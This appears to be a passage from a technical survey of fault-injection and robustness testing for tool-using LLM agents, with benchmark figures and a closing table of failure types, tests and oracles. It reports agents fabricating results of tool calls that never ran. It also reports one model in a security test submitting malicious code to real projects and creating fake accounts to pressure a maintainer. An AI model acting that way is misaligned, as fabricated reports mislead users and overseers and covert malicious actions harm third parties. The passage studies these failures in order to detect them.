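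The invoice experiment shows how much these mistakes depend on the model. Huang and colleagues' published counts total 5,860 errors. In 93% of them the agent never made a proper call, in 7% it sent wrong arguments, and in eight cases the tool itself raised an error. The researchers read 200 of the failures to make a call, all from three weaker models. In about 68%, the model had written an ordinary reply instead of calling the tool. In the rest the call was malformed, for instance with the name of a tool that didn't exist. GPT-4.1 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made none of the recorded errors. A good model can therefore avoid these errors almost entirely on a narrow routine task, although the newer models in ToolFailBench still skipped many calls.

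Misread outputs and requests are harder to eliminate. In one shop run, the agent received a list of products and reported the wrong number of available T-shirts. In a third of the failed shop runs, the critical failure was that the agent had too little information about what the customer wanted. Changing a tool's response can't imitate this lack of information, but a tester can alter the customer's request instead. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) alters requests as well as the tools' interfaces, outputs and runtime environment.

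*STAGE-Claw* (2026) reports "tool failure" in 95.4% of failed runs, but the label refers to calendar, notes, reminder or email entries that the agents left out, left incomplete or put in the wrong place. A robustness test's oracle would expose these mistakes without any injected fault, by comparing the stored records with the intended result. The clean control runs of a fault-injection experiment can therefore reveal them without extra testing. The tester must report those runs separately, because subtracting the clean score from the faulted score removes the failures that occur in both.

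### Tool calls that never happened

Some agents report results from tool calls that never ran. In his experiment with wrong arguments, Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but its answer stated a tool's result or claimed a completed action.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Fabricated, by rule | Fabricated, by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 63% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
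| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 95% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 41% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 24% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 200 | 39% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 60% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 200 | 15% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 14% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 12% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 200 | 30% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 200 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
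| GPT-4o | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 200 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

The rule gives lower bounds because it missed about a third of the runs that the judge considered fabricated and rarely flagged any that the judge considered honest.

These figures depend on the harness as well as the model. The harness flaw described earlier, which let a final answer pre-empt a tool call, accounted for 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no call. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of its runs here but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The simulated tools probably did not cause the fabrication, because in a pilot with four OpenAI models and 80 other tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

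Soni reports much lower rates of invented output, between 0.1 and 2.4%, but these measure a different behavior because ToolFailBench applies that label only after an agent calls the tool. It counts an answer without a call as a skipped tool, even if the agent claims to have made one. The harness also runs the call before it asks for the final answer.

Comparing fault-injected runs with clean ones won't reveal this kind of fabrication. By the stricter validator's count, Gemini 2.0 Flash fabricated results in 51% of its clean runs and the same share of its fault-injected runs. Checking the log of executed calls reveals the problem directly.

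Checking the numbers in the answer works less well. Gurram tried a monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number that no tool had returned. The monitor withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but without it the agent had failed only about a quarter of those tasks, as judged by a rough word-matching test. This was partly because the monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values.

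### Long runs and harmful actions

A short test with one fault provides little evidence about mistakes that accumulate. In the 44 failed runs of the general web and file agent, Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures, almost seven per run, and the median run had 33 steps. The agents recovered from some of these failures, so the researchers looked for the first one from which the agent didn't recover.

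Even a low error rate matters over many steps. If an agent has a 2% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through three steps without one 94% of the time (0.98³) but 33 steps only 51% of the time (0.98³³). In practice the steps aren't independent, because an early misreading can affect every later step.

Agents can also act harmfully when every tool works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that during one of its cybersecurity tests, the model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to real people's software and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. To catch such actions, testers need both tasks that offer a harmful shortcut and an oracle that checks whether the agent's actions were permitted.

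### Whether one call is enough

Ballista tests one function call at a time. Kropp and colleagues argued that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because earlier calls matter mainly through the state they leave behind, and a constructor can create that state directly. The results largely support this, since single calls reproduced almost all the failures, though not the delayed crash on Digital Unix.

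The argument carries over well to tool servers, whose state consists mostly of database records and login sessions. An agent's state also includes the conversation, which a tester can construct as well. He and colleagues define each test case partly by everything the agent has written and read up to the fault. *Failure-Transparent Agents* likewise sets the failed result before the model writes its reply. If the tester wants to know only what the agent tells the customer right after an error, a prepared conversation and one reply may be enough.

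A prepared conversation can include steps the tested model would never take, such as sending a refund without looking up the order. The test then measures how the model continues after a mistake it didn't make.

A bigger problem is that a constructor can't set what happens after the call returns. A test of `fstat()` ends at that point, but when a refund agent receives a false "refunded", the outcome depends on whether and when it checks the payment records. In SSCBench, such checks varied even between repeated runs of the same case. Double payments, retry loops and recovery take several calls to appear, so tests for them have to let the agent continue.

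Faults can also interact. Zheng and colleagues combined several kinds of disturbance and found failure patterns that the results for each kind alone didn't explain. In the shop, a timeout and out-of-date payment records might together cause a double payment that neither would cause alone. The agent correctly checks the records before it retries, but they are a few minutes old and don't show the first payment, so it sends a second one.

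### Whether realistic tasks make fault tests unnecessary

Misread outputs and departures from instructions caused more than half of the failures that Barke and colleagues examined, and ordinary tasks reveal both. Long tasks also expose accumulated errors that short fault tests miss. This gives some support to skipping fault injection and giving agents long, realistic tasks instead, on the theory that any weakness that matters will eventually show up.

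Rare faults seldom occur in benchmark tasks, and a benchmark that never loses a tool response can't reveal whether an agent would mishandle a lost one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that common benchmarks such as ToolBench and AgentBench assume accurate responses.

Tests with live tools can also miss rare faults. Suppose a payment provider loses the response to one refund in 1,000. A shop that makes 100,000 refunds a year would meet about 100 such cases, but a test with 500 refunds has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing none. The tester would need about 3,000 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a single case wouldn't show how often the agent issues the refund twice. A fault injector can drop the response in every run.

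Kropp and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that testing an operating system under a representative workload may miss problems that appear only when another module passes on a bad value or the system meets unusual conditions. Realistic tasks are better for predicting failure rates in normal operation, which robustness tests aren't designed to predict.

A tester can inject faults into realistic tasks. This works best when a program can inspect the resulting state. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) builds on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard because its multi-turn tasks come with executable environments that show what the agent changed.

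Which tests deserve more effort depends on the agent. If an agent fails 20% of ordinary refund requests and tool faults affect 2% of requests, handling every fault correctly could prevent at most a tenth as many failures as fixing the ordinary ones. Once ordinary failures fall below 1%, faults may well become the larger problem. They deserve attention sooner if they cause double payments.

### Failures, tests and oracles

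In this table, "caught" means an unmodified classic robustness test exposes the failure. For failures that fault injection misses, the second column gives a better test.

| Failure | Test | Oracle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server crashes on a bad argument | malformed arguments sent straight to the server | crash or unhandled exception | caught |
| The harness stops with an unhandled exception | error or invalid response from a tool | abnormal end of the run | caught |
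| The run hangs | response withheld | time limit | caught |
| The agent retries endlessly | permanent error | step or time limit | caught |
| The agent repeats a payment after a timeout | real call made, response withheld | number of payments | caught with a new fault operator |
| The agent believes a false report of success | change suppressed, "success" returned | agent's messages against the records, plus the evidence it had seen | caught with a new operator and oracle |
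| The agent invents a result after an error | error from a required tool, with and without pressure from the user | each claim against the results received | caught with a new oracle |
| The agent picks the wrong tool or misreads the request | ordinary and ambiguous requests | written statement of what the user wants | missed |
| The agent ignores a correct result | working tool that returns a surprising value | answer against the returned value | missed |
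| The agent reports a call that never ran | clean runs | log of executed calls | missed |
| Errors build up over many steps | long tasks, repeated | final records and a review of the steps | missed |
| The agent does harm through working tools | tasks with a harmful shortcut | rules on permitted actions and their effects | missed |
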